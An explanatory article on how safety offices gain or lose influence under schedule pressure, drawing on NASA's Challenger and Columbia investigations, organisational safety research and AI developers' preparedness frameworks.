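# The influence of safety staff and safety offices in technology firms under schedule pressure

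## What is a safety office, and what does it mean for it to have influence?

A safety office is the unit of an organisation in which safety staff work. Safety staff are employees whose main job is to find, judge or reduce the harm that a product or operation may cause, rather than to build or sell it. The office's name varies. NASA, the US space agency, has an Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. Social media companies tend to have "trust and safety" teams, and developers of artificial intelligence have used names such as safety systems, preparedness and responsible AI. In each case, another group makes the product, wants to release it by a certain date and, at least formally, needs the safety office's view first.

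A safety office has influence if the organisation acts differently because of it. An organisation can employ hundreds of safety staff and still launch exactly what it would have launched without them.

### What safety staff do before a launch

The work usually starts with hazard analysis. Safety staff identify the ways the product could hurt someone, how likely and how bad each would be, and what would prevent it. Then they run tests, or examine other people's, to see whether the preventive measures work. In a review, they present the open problems to the managers who will decide, and at the end someone from the safety office signs off or declines to. After the launch, they investigate whatever went wrong and use the findings in the next hazard analysis.

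For US Air Force rockets, much of this fell to the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts, describes how the centre's staff began with the design requirements, reviewed the hardware and software, and wrote a formal letter stating that the vehicle was ready. After the flight they evaluated what had happened and passed the findings to later missions. NASA's own safety office carries out independent assessments and, by NASA's description, gives recommendations for critical safety decisions. Before a launch, the agency's heads of safety, engineering and health jointly review unresolved problems and compliance with requirements, so that each can "concur or non-concur" when the programme (the unit that builds and flies the vehicle)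 proposes to go ahead, according to NASA's *Safety and Mission Assurance (SMA) Audits, Reviews, and Assessments* (2025).

An AI developer follows much the same steps for different hazards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the procedure at the company behind ChatGPT. Staff work out how a model might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, then test whether the model can do it. They may also ask outside experts to try to break the safeguards. An internal panel of safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations based on the results. The company publishes details in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, and keeps teams to respond to incidents after release.

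Safety staff produce judgements about the product that builders make. Builders do safety work too, and an engineer who makes a bracket twice as strong as it needs to be may have done more for safety than a month of reviews. But that engineer's managers mostly want to know whether the bracket works and when it will be ready. The value of safety staff is harder to see because their work succeeds when no accident happens. If they hold up a launch for two weeks, everyone can see the delay, but nobody can point to an accident it prevented.

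### Influence and where it comes from

Safety staff have influence to the degree that decisions come out differently because they took part. This is hard to see from outside, because we can't observe how the same decision would have gone without them. Counting refusals is not enough. A safety office that has not refused a launch in ten years may simply approve whatever it receives. Or the builders may know what the office would refuse and fix those things beforehand, in which case it has a great deal of influence without needing to use its veto.

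A count of hours worked cannot measure a safety office's influence. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals spent most of their days on paperwork, demonstrations that the organisation was safe, and social activity around safety. The professionals found it harder to change the physical conditions of the work within the organisation, and many could not say what a given task was for. An office can also have influence and be wrong, as when it changes a decision by delaying a safe product and costs the company money for no benefit.

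An office can draw influence from four sources. Formal power is a veto or a signature that a launch requires. Its strongest form is stop authority, the formal power to halt or delay a launch or operation. Access means being present while people are making a decision, early enough to affect it. Information means knowing what the builders know, including which tests went badly and which workarounds nobody wrote down. Standing means that when a safety engineer says a problem is serious, others take it as probably true.

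A safety office can have access to managers but little standing in the organization, or the reverse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found problems with both at NASA. The engineers studying the damage to the shuttle had little direct connection to the managers running the flight, and careers in safety had lost prestige.

Research on safety professionals points the same way, though most of it concerns people who protect workers, and a factory safety adviser's position is only roughly like that of someone reviewing a rocket or a language model. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017) reviewed the literature in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* and counted 25 factors that shape the role. They found that safety professionals deal with the rest of the organisation through authority, but also through challenge, influence and alliance. For *Benefactor or burden* (2018), they interviewed people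 at an energy company, who described contradictions in the role, including a tension between formal authority and the influence that comes from good relationships.

Relying on authority may not work very well. *Influencing organizational decision-makers* (Madigan, Way and colleagues, 2020) compared the tactics that workplace health and safety professionals use on decision-makers. Reasoned argument and appeals to values were more effective than trading favours or "legitimating", which means citing one's authority or the rules. If that holds for launches, a safety office that has to rely on its sign-off authority is already in a weak position.

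A safety office can have the formal power to stop a release and still have little influence over it, as an invented case shows. A company that makes battery packs for homes plans to ship a new one on the first of October. The head of safety must sign a release form before any pack ships. On the Tuesday before, the product managers and the lead engineer meet, without inviting the head of safety, to discuss two cells that swelled in a heat test. They decide that the supplier sent a bad batch, and retest with new cells. On Thursday evening the head of safety receives the form with a two-page summary that lists all cells as within limits. The swollen cells are recorded in the engineers' own test logs, which the safety office cannot open. The head of safety has heard a rumour about the cells and asks about it. The lead engineer replies that the safety office held up a charger for three weeks last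 spring over a fault that turned out to be harmless. The chief executive, who has already booked the lorries, agrees with the engineer.

The head of safety could still refuse, but would have to do so alone and without evidence, against people who have seen the data, and so signs the form. No one overruled the safety office, and the file will record its approval of the launch, but the company would have made the same decision if the post had been vacant.

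Even without a required signature or any other formal power, a head of safety who had sat in Tuesday's meeting with the logs open, and whose warnings had usually been sound, might well have got the original batch investigated. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also lacks a veto of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends anything from approval to stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leaders may approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees what they do. These rules establish who holds formal power, but how often the advice changes the outcome depends on the group's access, information and standing.

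### Schedule pressure, and why schedules are useful anyway

Schedule pressure is how much decision-makers feel they stand to lose by missing a launch or delivery date. A deadline that everyone expects to slip exerts little pressure, while one tied to a contract penalty, a rival's launch or a public promise by the chief executive may exert a lot. Because the pressure depends on what people feel, members of the same organisation can disagree about whether it exists. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia investigation, as saying that managers "to a person" denied any schedule pressure on the shuttle programme, while workers, also to a person, reported plenty.

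Researchers have tried to pin the idea down with numbers. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, took the time a team estimated for a project, subtracted the time managers allowed, and divided the result by the team's estimate:

pressure = (team's estimate − time allowed) ÷ team's estimate

If a team asks for ten months and gets eight, the pressure is 0.2. This is measurable, but it reflects only how tight the schedule is, not what happens if the team overruns. Two projects can both score 0.2 even if one can slip by a month without anyone minding and the other would lose its only customer if it did the same.

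Schedules are still useful. Parts suppliers, test sites and advertising departments need to know when to be ready, and a date forces people to stop adding features and finish. At the press conference where his board released its findings, Gehman said that "schedules are not bad, they're good managing tools," and added that his own board had accused him of putting schedule pressure on them, according to SpaceRef's *Full Transcript of CAIB Press Conference August 26, 2003 (part 4)* (2003). It worried him that some parts of NASA denied the pressure while others were "screaming" about it.

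Some evidence suggests that moderate pressure is useful. In data that one large information technology firm collected between 1984 and 1994, Nan and colleagues found that projects took longer under very low or very high pressure than under moderate pressure. Software quality showed no significant change. They calculated that projects finished soonest when managers cut the team's estimate by 55 per cent, but that exact figure is hard to believe and may reflect how that firm's teams made estimates more than the effect of deadlines in general. The sample was also small, so the study could easily have missed a real loss of quality.

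*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues were also wary of the U-shaped result because the 2003 paper left out its sample size. But their review also includes findings in favour of deadlines. In one experiment, software testers under time pressure found fewer defects each but more per hour, so several of them together could have found 71 per cent more defects for the same total effort, with some extra work to remove duplicates. In another, people under high time pressure were less willing to continue with a failing project, which is often the right decision.

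A deadline can improve checking as well as building if there are enough people to do the checking. The timing is difficult, though, because quality assurance is the last step before a software release and so happens just before the most critical deadline, as Kuutila and colleagues point out. A final safety review happens at the same stage.

### Safety culture and safety climate

How people respond to pressure depends partly on their organization's safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how much safety counts when it conflicts with other goals. Safety climate is a narrower term for what employees say in surveys about the priority their managers give to safety.

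Writers often use "safety climate" and "safety culture" interchangeably, partly because the meanings of the words have shifted. In the 1970s, "climate" was the usual word for the general character of an organisation, and "culture" gradually took over that meaning in the 1980s. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, separates them by depth. Climate consists of attitudes to safety, which researchers can collect by questionnaire. Culture consists of the convictions underlying those attitudes, which researchers usually have to study through observation and interviews because people may not be aware of their own deepest assumptions. For example, an employee can sincerely tick "management puts safety first" on a questionnaire and still know, without ever having put it into words, that nobody at the firm delays a launch.

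NASA defines safety culture in part as "how an organization behaves when no one is watching." The agency relies on surveys to monitor it, nominally every two years, and advises its centres to consider an extra one when a new director arrives.

Gehman also preferred to talk about behaviour. He said that a leader may say safety comes first, but if that leader also makes a programme manager travel in every month to report on the schedule, staff will conclude that the schedule matters more. Culture in this sense is also slow to change. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described it as a force that can persist through reorganisations and the reassignment of key people. This persistence could help a safety office that has just lost its protector, but it could also defeat a well-intentioned new head.

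### Who controls the office, and who has to prove what

A reporting line is the chain of managers that a unit answers to and that sets its budget, pay and promotions. It matters for a safety office because the managers at the top of that chain may also be waiting for the office's approval.

A safety office is independent to the extent that the managers whose work it checks do not control it. It does not have to be a separate organisation. Steven Wallace, another member of the Columbia board, explained at a press conference transcribed by SpaceRef that the board wanted safety functions separate from the programme responsible for the schedule, but was not asking for them to leave NASA. An office with its own director and its own floor of the building is still not very independent if the programme it checks pays for its staff. A drawback of independence is that staff who work at a distance from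 the builders may hear about problems later.

Turnover is the rate at which people leave a unit or post and are replaced. It can change at the same time as the reporting line. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. By contrast, the director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme serves for at least eight years.

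The burden of proof falls either on the builders, to show that a launch is safe, or on the safety staff, to show that it is unsafe. Where it falls decides what happens when nobody is sure. Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, gave the example of a ship's captain with a failing part, who must persuade a separate engineering authority that the ship is fit before sailing. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle programme could grant its own exceptions. OpenAI commits to justifying in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, and says it has treated some models as dangerous because its staff could not rule the danger out. In the invented battery company, the burden fell on the safety staff, whatever the release form required, because doubt was not enough to stop the lorries.

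These definitions raise two questions. What happens to a safety office when it is subordinate to a schedule, so that the people who must meet the date also control its budget, its access and its staff's careers? And what further effect does unstable leadership have, when heads of safety leave and the managers above them change? The second problem can arise without the first. Formal powers are written down, so they remain when someone resigns, but access and standing mostly belong to the people who built them up over years, as does much of the information. An office could therefore keep all its formal powers and still lose much of its influence when its head leaves.

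## How does schedule pressure weaken a safety office?

Schedule pressure can weaken a safety office even when no manager tells staff to ignore the office. Some of the damage comes from the order in which a company does its work.

### Testing comes last

Suppose a company plans to release a product in 20 weeks, with 16 weeks for building it and four for safety testing. If building takes 19 weeks and the release date doesn't move, one week is left for testing. An overrun of less than a fifth in building has then cut the safety staff's time by three-quarters.

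Nan and colleagues measure schedule pressure as the share by which managers cut a team's estimate. The whole project needed 23 weeks and got 20, a pressure of 0.13, while the safety testers needed four weeks and got one, a pressure of 0.75. A manager who looks only at the whole project sees a slightly tight schedule and misses the much greater pressure on the testers.

A shorter test also finds fewer faults. Suppose the product has a serious fault, and each week of testing has a one-in-three chance of exposing it. Four weeks would expose it about 80 per cent of the time, and one week only 33 per cent. Even if the testers find the fault in their single week, nobody has time to fix it and test again, so the company must either miss the date or ship the product with the fault.

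Safety staff can protect themselves against schedule slips to some extent by testing components during development, but they can test how the parts behave together only once the product is finished. Early warning of a slip would also help, but they may not get it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Engineers routinely hid serious design problems because they feared their managers' reaction. At one firm, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each overstated their own progress and hoped that someone else's defect would be discovered first. In a firm like that, managers may learn of a three-week slip only when testing is all that is left to shorten.

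### Delays that find nothing

If schedule pressure takes three weeks from a safety office, the office could ask for them back, but even a worthwhile delay usually produces no visible benefit.

Suppose that a week's delay costs $10 million, and that an extra week of testing has a 2 per cent chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cost the company $1 billion. The expected value of the week is

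0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

which is twice its cost. A company that can afford the bet should take it every time. But 98 times in 100 the testers find nothing, the company is $10 million poorer, and the safety office looks as if it was wrong.

A safety office can go many years without catching a failure. After ten such delays, the company has spent $100 million, and there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them has caught anything. The office would need 35 delays before it was more likely than not to have caught one failure, which would take more than 17 years at two delays a year.

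Even a fair-minded manager would have trouble telling a good safety office from an overcautious one. If the real chance of catching the fault were 0.5 per cent, the week's delay would be worth only $5 million, less than it cost. Ten such delays would find nothing 95 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the office whose delays were worth the money. Ten fruitless delays should therefore lower a manager's opinion of the office a little. In practice they may lower it a lot, and at the invented battery company a single false alarm about a charger was enough to do that.

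"Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", by Repenning and Sterman, takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. People who rescue a late project, by contrast, get plenty of credit. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that the company's culture "rewards the heroes" and that this was how the leader had been promoted. Over time such people fill the senior posts and favour others like themselves, so a head of safety who wants another week will often have to ask someone who was promoted for meeting deadlines.

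### The burden of proof moves

Announcing a release date also means that the product goes out unless someone stops it, and that person has to supply the reasons. Without a date, someone has to show that the product is ready before it goes out. The burden of proof can shift in this way without any change to the release rules.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and later worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident. In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan (2006) reports that in both cases managers asked worried engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, although the normal rule was to prove that it was safe. Managers also wanted numbers, and engineers who had a concern but not enough data raised it up to a certain level and then fell silent.

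Shortened testing makes this worse because it leaves safety staff with less data just when a lack of data counts against them. In the 20-week example, the testers would miss the fault two times in three, and would then go into the final review with no test result to support their suspicion. A safety office with its own money could run more tests, but Vaughan found that NASA's internal safety units got their funding and authority from the organisation they were checking.

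A rule that objectors must give reasons is meant to filter out weak objections, but it will also filter out sound ones when the staff who hold them have had no time to gather evidence. The rule still has some merit, because every complicated product has open doubts, and if any doubt were enough to stop a launch, there would be no launches. The introduction to *NASA Cultures*, summarising the political scientist La Porte, points out that NASA would also fail in its mission if the shuttle never flew.

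### Normalisation of deviance

The safety staff described so far were worried but could not prove there was a problem. Vaughan's best-known idea, the normalisation of deviance, explains how that worry can fade. People gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. "Deviance" here means a departure from what the design allows and does not imply misconduct.

When a part does something its specification rules out, engineers inspect the damage, calculate how much more the part could take, and conclude that there is a margin of safety. The vehicle flies again. When the damage recurs or gets somewhat worse, they compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design. This happened on the space shuttle with the eroding O-ring seals that destroyed Challenger and the falling foam that destroyed Columbia.

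The warnings about the shuttle were easy to misread. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one without, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage occurred in such unusual conditions that nobody expected it to happen again. Eventually damage became so common that engineers considered it normal. Every mission also had anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, so one more did not stand out.

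Safe returns were weak evidence that the damage was acceptable, though each one seemed to confirm it. NASA flew 24 shuttle missions without a disaster before it lost Challenger. If every flight had carried a one-in-50 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes in a row would still have been 62 per cent.

Schedule pressure matters most when the danger is ambiguous. Vaughan points out that NASA did stop flights to repair clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but it would not spend the time and money to thoroughly analyze a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. So NASA kept to its schedule in the doubtful cases, where a safety office's arguments are most needed.

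By then the safety office may not know there is anything to argue about. Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from people who could intervene. The project engineers had decided that the damage was acceptable, and they reported that conclusion upwards without the earlier doubts. Safety staff heard of a problem only if the engineers had classed it as serious.

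Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) argue in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* that Vaughan's theory oversimplifies the engineering and gives little practical guidance. The second criticism is partly justified. Engineers have to accept some odd behaviour in any complex machine, and they go through much the same steps whether the oddity turns out to be harmless or fatal. The difference is easy to see after an accident. Vaughan herself warns against judging the decisions in hindsight, but her theory doesn't include a test that the engineers could have used at the time.

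### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

Normalisation of deviance concerns how people interpret a particular problem. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a more general account, in which an organisation can become less safe even when there is no warning sign to misread.

He pictured the organisation's work as taking place inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically. Beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable to staff. Beyond the third, the limit of acceptable performance, an accident may happen. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Staff look for ways to do the job with less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both movements bring the work closer to the limit of acceptable performance.

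Schedule pressure can weaken a safety office without anyone planning it. People vary how they work from day to day to suit local conditions, and Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. Under steady pressure from two sides, the variations add up to a drift.

The drift is hard to notice because dangerous systems usually have several layers of protection. If a crew skips one check, the other layers still prevent an accident. The danger of skipping it depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which the crew can't see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetables to save money, and together those decisions created the conditions for the accident.

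In this picture, a safety office pushes in the opposite direction. Rasmussen argued that safety campaigns can do this, but only while they continue, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. Wider safety margins don't solve the problem either, because people adapt and use them up. He thought it more promising to show people where the boundary lies and let them learn to work near it. If he was right, a safety office may do more good by telling builders how much margin they have left than by asking for more.

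Rasmussen also expected that moving from detailed rules to general safety objectives would make the traditional, separate safety organisation obsolete, because safety would become part of ordinary decisions. This is a strange conclusion to draw from his model, because the push for safety would then be left to the same managers who feel the pressure to cut costs.

The model is a persuasive explanation of why careful people can end up running a dangerous operation, but it is a diagram without units, so no one can use it to measure how close a given firm is to the limit. Rasmussen drew his evidence for the drift largely from court reports written after disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl.

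### Loops that feed themselves

Rasmussen's pressures push steadily. Repenning and Sterman describe pressure that increases because of its own effects.

In one account, a team's output depends on how many hours people work and how capable their process is. Managers who want more output can press people to work harder, which helps at once but only while the pressure lasts. They can also have people improve the process through training, maintenance or removing the causes of defects. Those gains last longer but take months or years to appear.

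When people have no spare hours left, they make time for production by cutting back on improvement work. Output rises at first because the process doesn't deteriorate as soon as someone skips maintenance. Once it does, output falls short again and managers apply more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

They use a small example to show why managers don't notice the trap. A firm needs six more hours of productive work per person each week, and managers demand it. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and four by dropping training and improvement work. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and conclude that the workers had been slacking. The managers have overestimated the effect of their pressure on effort by a factor of three. When the process breaks down months later, they are unlikely to connect it with their demand and more likely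 to decide that people are slacking again.

Repenning and Sterman studied production and product development, not safety offices, but hazard analysis resembles maintenance in that skipping it saves time now and any harm comes later. A manager who cuts safety testing from four weeks to one, ships on time and has no accident may conclude that the other three weeks were unnecessary and schedule only one week in the next plan.

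Some firms did invest in preventing breakdowns, and their equipment failed less often or cost less to maintain. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent during the first six months of the prevention programme. Managers persisted because they had played a simulation game in which costs rose before they fell, and the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. At Du Pont plants with a similar programme, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent, while they rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants without one.

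Prevention can earn credit when people can count what it prevents. Pump failures at the Lima refinery fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. A safety office that guards against one disaster in 50 launches has no such numbers to show.

### A simulation of an independent safety authority

Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put loops of this kind into a computer model of NASA to learn what would make an independent technical authority succeed or fail. The agency was setting up this authority after the Columbia accident. It was a body of senior engineers, with their own budget and chain of managers, who would make technical decisions that affected safety.

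They used system dynamics, a method that simulates how quantities such as staff, backlog and risk build up or drain away as they affect one another. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, divided the model into nine connected parts:

| Part of the model | Some of its variables |
|---|---|
| Launch rate | Managers' expectations, schedule pressure, backlog, launch delays |
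| Perceived success | Run of successful launches, recent accidents |
| Safety resources | Priority of safety and of launches, budget pressure |
| Safety staff | Numbers, experience, rates of hiring and departure |
| Safety effort | Staff skill and motivation, quality of lessons learned |
| Learning from incidents | Share of problems reported, fear of reporting, waivers of requirements |
| Shuttle ageing | Age of the vehicles, maintenance, upgrades |
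| Technical authority | Credibility, power, workload, ability to attract respected engineers |
| Risk | Incidents and accidents, inspections, hazard analysis |

Several feedback loops link schedule pressure to cuts in safety work. Successful launches raise managers' expectations, which increases pressure for more launches. Success also makes safety look like a solved problem, so managers move money elsewhere. Risk then grows, but an accident may not happen for years, so the cuts appear harmless in the meantime. Safety work also delays some launches, which gives managers another reason to cut it.

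The authority's reputation is also self-reinforcing. A prestigious authority attracts good engineers, whose work adds to its prestige, but if its reputation falls, good engineers stay away and it falls further. Workload can build on itself in a similar way. When incidents increase, the authority's staff can investigate faster for a while, but then they cut corners and their fixes get worse, which leads to more incidents.

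Dulac and colleagues ran the model 200 times and randomly varied the authority's settings by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In every run, the authority's effectiveness and credibility rose quickly at first. In more than 75 per cent of the runs they then declined slowly as complacency set in, levelled off, and kept risk low for a long time, while in the other runs they collapsed.

Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, trace the collapses to combinations of settings such as too few resources and no power to affect operational decisions. Past a tipping point, accidents became frequent. The simulated agency responded by spending more on safety analysis, but the authority had already lost too much credibility for this to help. The authority's overloaded staff began to waive many requirements so that the shuttle could keep flying.

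Those waivers gave poor early warning because they accumulated only when risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation rose sooner. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues thought the authority's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers was one of the most promising indicators, because employees know which jobs are prestigious.

An authority could also weaken itself by being too strict. The group listed blocking safe decisions and deciding too slowly among the ways it might fail, and noted that either would lose it support. In the $10 million example, a safety office loses support in the same way even when its delays are worth the money.

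The 75 per cent figure depends on the values the researchers chose and how far they varied them, so it does not estimate a real authority's chance of success. The finding that an authority lowers risk at all is also partly built in. Leveson and colleagues state that it follows from assuming that the authority would have highly regarded staff, more power, and employees who could report problems without fear. They checked the model by asking experts to review it and seeing whether its results looked reasonable. The runs are more useful for showing that, if the loops are roughly right, modest differences in resources and power can determine whether an authority lasts or becomes useless.

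The 2007 report applied the method to the development of a new spacecraft, with help from 44 NASA employees. Enforcing the schedule too aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 per cent but did a lot of harm to safety. Pressure wore people out, so they made more mistakes and then had to redo the work. Giving safety a higher priority lowered costs, because good safety advice early in the design reduced rework. This is compatible with Nan and colleagues' finding that moderate pressure helps, if the benefit disappears as pressure increases.

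### Did managers knowingly trade safety for time?

In Vaughan's account of NASA, managers and engineers believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe because they had followed the procedures. Vaughan rejects the explanation that managers weighed the schedule against people's lives and chose the schedule. At the critical moments before both accidents, the managers responsible thought that safety was not in question, so they concentrated on the risk of delaying later flights. Their willingness to ground the shuttle for a cracked fuel duct supports this reading, since it shows that they accepted delay when they believed there was a danger.

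Whether the extra week of testing seems worth its $10 million cost depends on how likely a manager thinks it is to prevent a loss. A manager who accepts that the week has a 2 per cent chance of preventing a $1 billion loss should value it at $20 million, and is knowingly gambling by refusing it. A manager who puts the chance at one in 10,000 values the week at $100,000 and will refuse it without feeling that anything has been given up.

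Most of the mechanisms still hold despite Vaughan's objection, because they don't require anyone to act in bad faith. A late build shortens testing whatever managers believe, and Rasmussen's drift comes from people who can each see only their own part of the system. But the objection does change when schedule pressure has its effect. If there was never time for a thorough analysis, managers may come to the launch review sincerely but mistakenly believing that the risk is small. This could also explain why shuttle managers told Gehman there was no schedule pressure, although people who had knowingly cut corners might have said the same.

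Vaughan's account of rule-following fits Challenger better than Columbia. Vaughan acknowledges that in the Columbia case the managers did not hold themselves to the rules. They blocked engineers' requests because the requests had not gone through the proper channels, and they asked the engineers for hard data while basing their own view of the risk on one influential person's opinion. This double standard doesn't prove that they thought the shuttle was in danger.

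In the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, some engineers knew they were cutting corners. One said, "We had a due date and we did whatever it took to hit it." But these engineers hid their shortcuts from their managers. As a result, staff can knowingly trade quality for time while their managers sincerely believe that no one is doing so.

A veto helps a safety office when a manager understands a risk and wants to take it anyway. But if safety staff get all their information from the builders, they will probably share the builders' mistaken confidence and see no reason to use the veto.

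## What did investigators find about NASA's safety offices?

The work of NASA's safety staff under schedule pressure is unusually well documented because outside investigators examined the agency after it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In February 2026, NASA published a third investigation, into a troubled test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule.

### Nobody invited the safety staff

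President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, to find out why Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The physical cause was a failed seal in a booster rocket. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Their 1986 report discusses this absence in a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program".

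On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and warned them that cold weather could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing. Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was for about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice, although their engineers still objected. Nobody had thought to invite a safety or quality engineer to the teleconference. The safety staff also had no representative on the Mission Management Team, which made the key decisions during the countdown.

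Even if Marshall's quality office had been invited to the call, its staff might have found it hard to object. The director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Anyone from the quality office who objected on the call would have done so in front of the science and engineering director's deputy.

A safety engineer who reported to someone outside Marshall could at least have passed the warning on. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, testified that he had decided not to tell the programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston about it. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the people who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts.

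The other safety offices were not well placed to help. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety units reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. Johnson had many safety engineers but lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. At headquarters, the Chief Engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent 25 per cent of their time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality assurance, and another spent 10 per cent.

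Safety staffing had also shrunk as the number of flights grew. After NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, Marshall's safety offices lost staff overall, and headquarters reorganised its own safety offices several times. NASA apparently reasoned that routine flights would need less checking. The Rogers Commission thought they needed more, because each additional flight produced anomalies that someone had to understand before the next one. Staff found O-ring erosion from the flight before Challenger's, but nobody had entered it in the problem-tracking system by the time Challenger took off.

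The Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel, which brought together engineers, project managers and astronauts, might have noticed the problem with the booster joints. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had effectively stopped working by 1980. When its first chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another panel that took on neither its members nor its functions. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body, was still active, but the commissioners found no sign that it had ever examined the joints in detail.

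### The missed O-ring trend

Each booster consisted of segments that workers joined at the launch site. In the shuttle's first nine flights, engineers found only one case of O-ring damage or leakage in these "field joints". From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the flights had such damage or leakage.

Nobody at NASA had analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that his office had the data and that, when properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you".

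That may be partly hindsight. "More than half" means that at least eight of the 15 flights just before Challenger's had damage. If those eight cases and the one earlier case had been scattered at random over the 24 flights, the chance of finding no more than one in the first nine would still have been about 5 per cent. The count was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove that anything had changed.

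O-ring erosion became common when NASA doubled the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, and hot gas could reach them through the holes. The commissioners thought this was a likely cause of the erosion. But in July 1985 managers told Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, that the higher pressure would reduce erosion. By then NASA had used it on four joints in the boosters' nozzles, and all four had eroded.

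A safety office is supposed to make this kind of comparison, because engineers who fix one problem at a time can easily miss it. Johnson's safety office had helped make it harder. Until 1983, project offices such as Marshall's had to report trends and all problems with flight-critical hardware to the programme's managers at Johnson. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, then submitted a change that removed most of this requirement. He later said the old rules had not been productive for an operational shuttle. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall did not send its monthly problem reports to those managers or to Johnson's safety directorate.

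The records were also wrong. From December 1982, NASA classed the field joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. But most of the problem reports listed it as having a backup, and the tracking system at Marshall still did so five weeks after the accident. Managers and safety engineers who relied on these records would have underestimated the danger.

### A launch constraint that stayed at Marshall

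Marshall formally recognised the danger in 1985. On a flight that spring, a nozzle O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.171 inches, though engineers had expected at most 0.070. The backup ring behind it eroded to eight times the expected maximum. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a notice that a safety problem is serious enough to justify not launching.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required project offices to tell the programme's managers about such constraints, but neither those managers nor Moore knew of this one. Mulloy testified that everyone had been told about the O-ring problem, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork from Challenger's readiness reviews.

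A launch constraint should require the builders to show that it is safe to fly, but this one had little effect because the manager responsible for delivering the boosters could also waive it. Safety staff outside Marshall did not know about the waivers, so they could not object to them.

### Two views of the schedule in 1986

The Rogers Commission described the pressure to fly more often as "unrelenting", but thought that NASA might have coped with it by keeping the thorough procedures of the Apollo moon programme. The Commission recommended a flight rate that matched NASA's resources.

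The House Committee on Science and Technology, in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), put more of the blame on the schedule. It concluded that NASA's drive towards 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launch operations, and accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure. The committee also disagreed that poor communication was the underlying problem, arguing that senior people at NASA and Thiokol had known about the joints for years and had made poor technical decisions.

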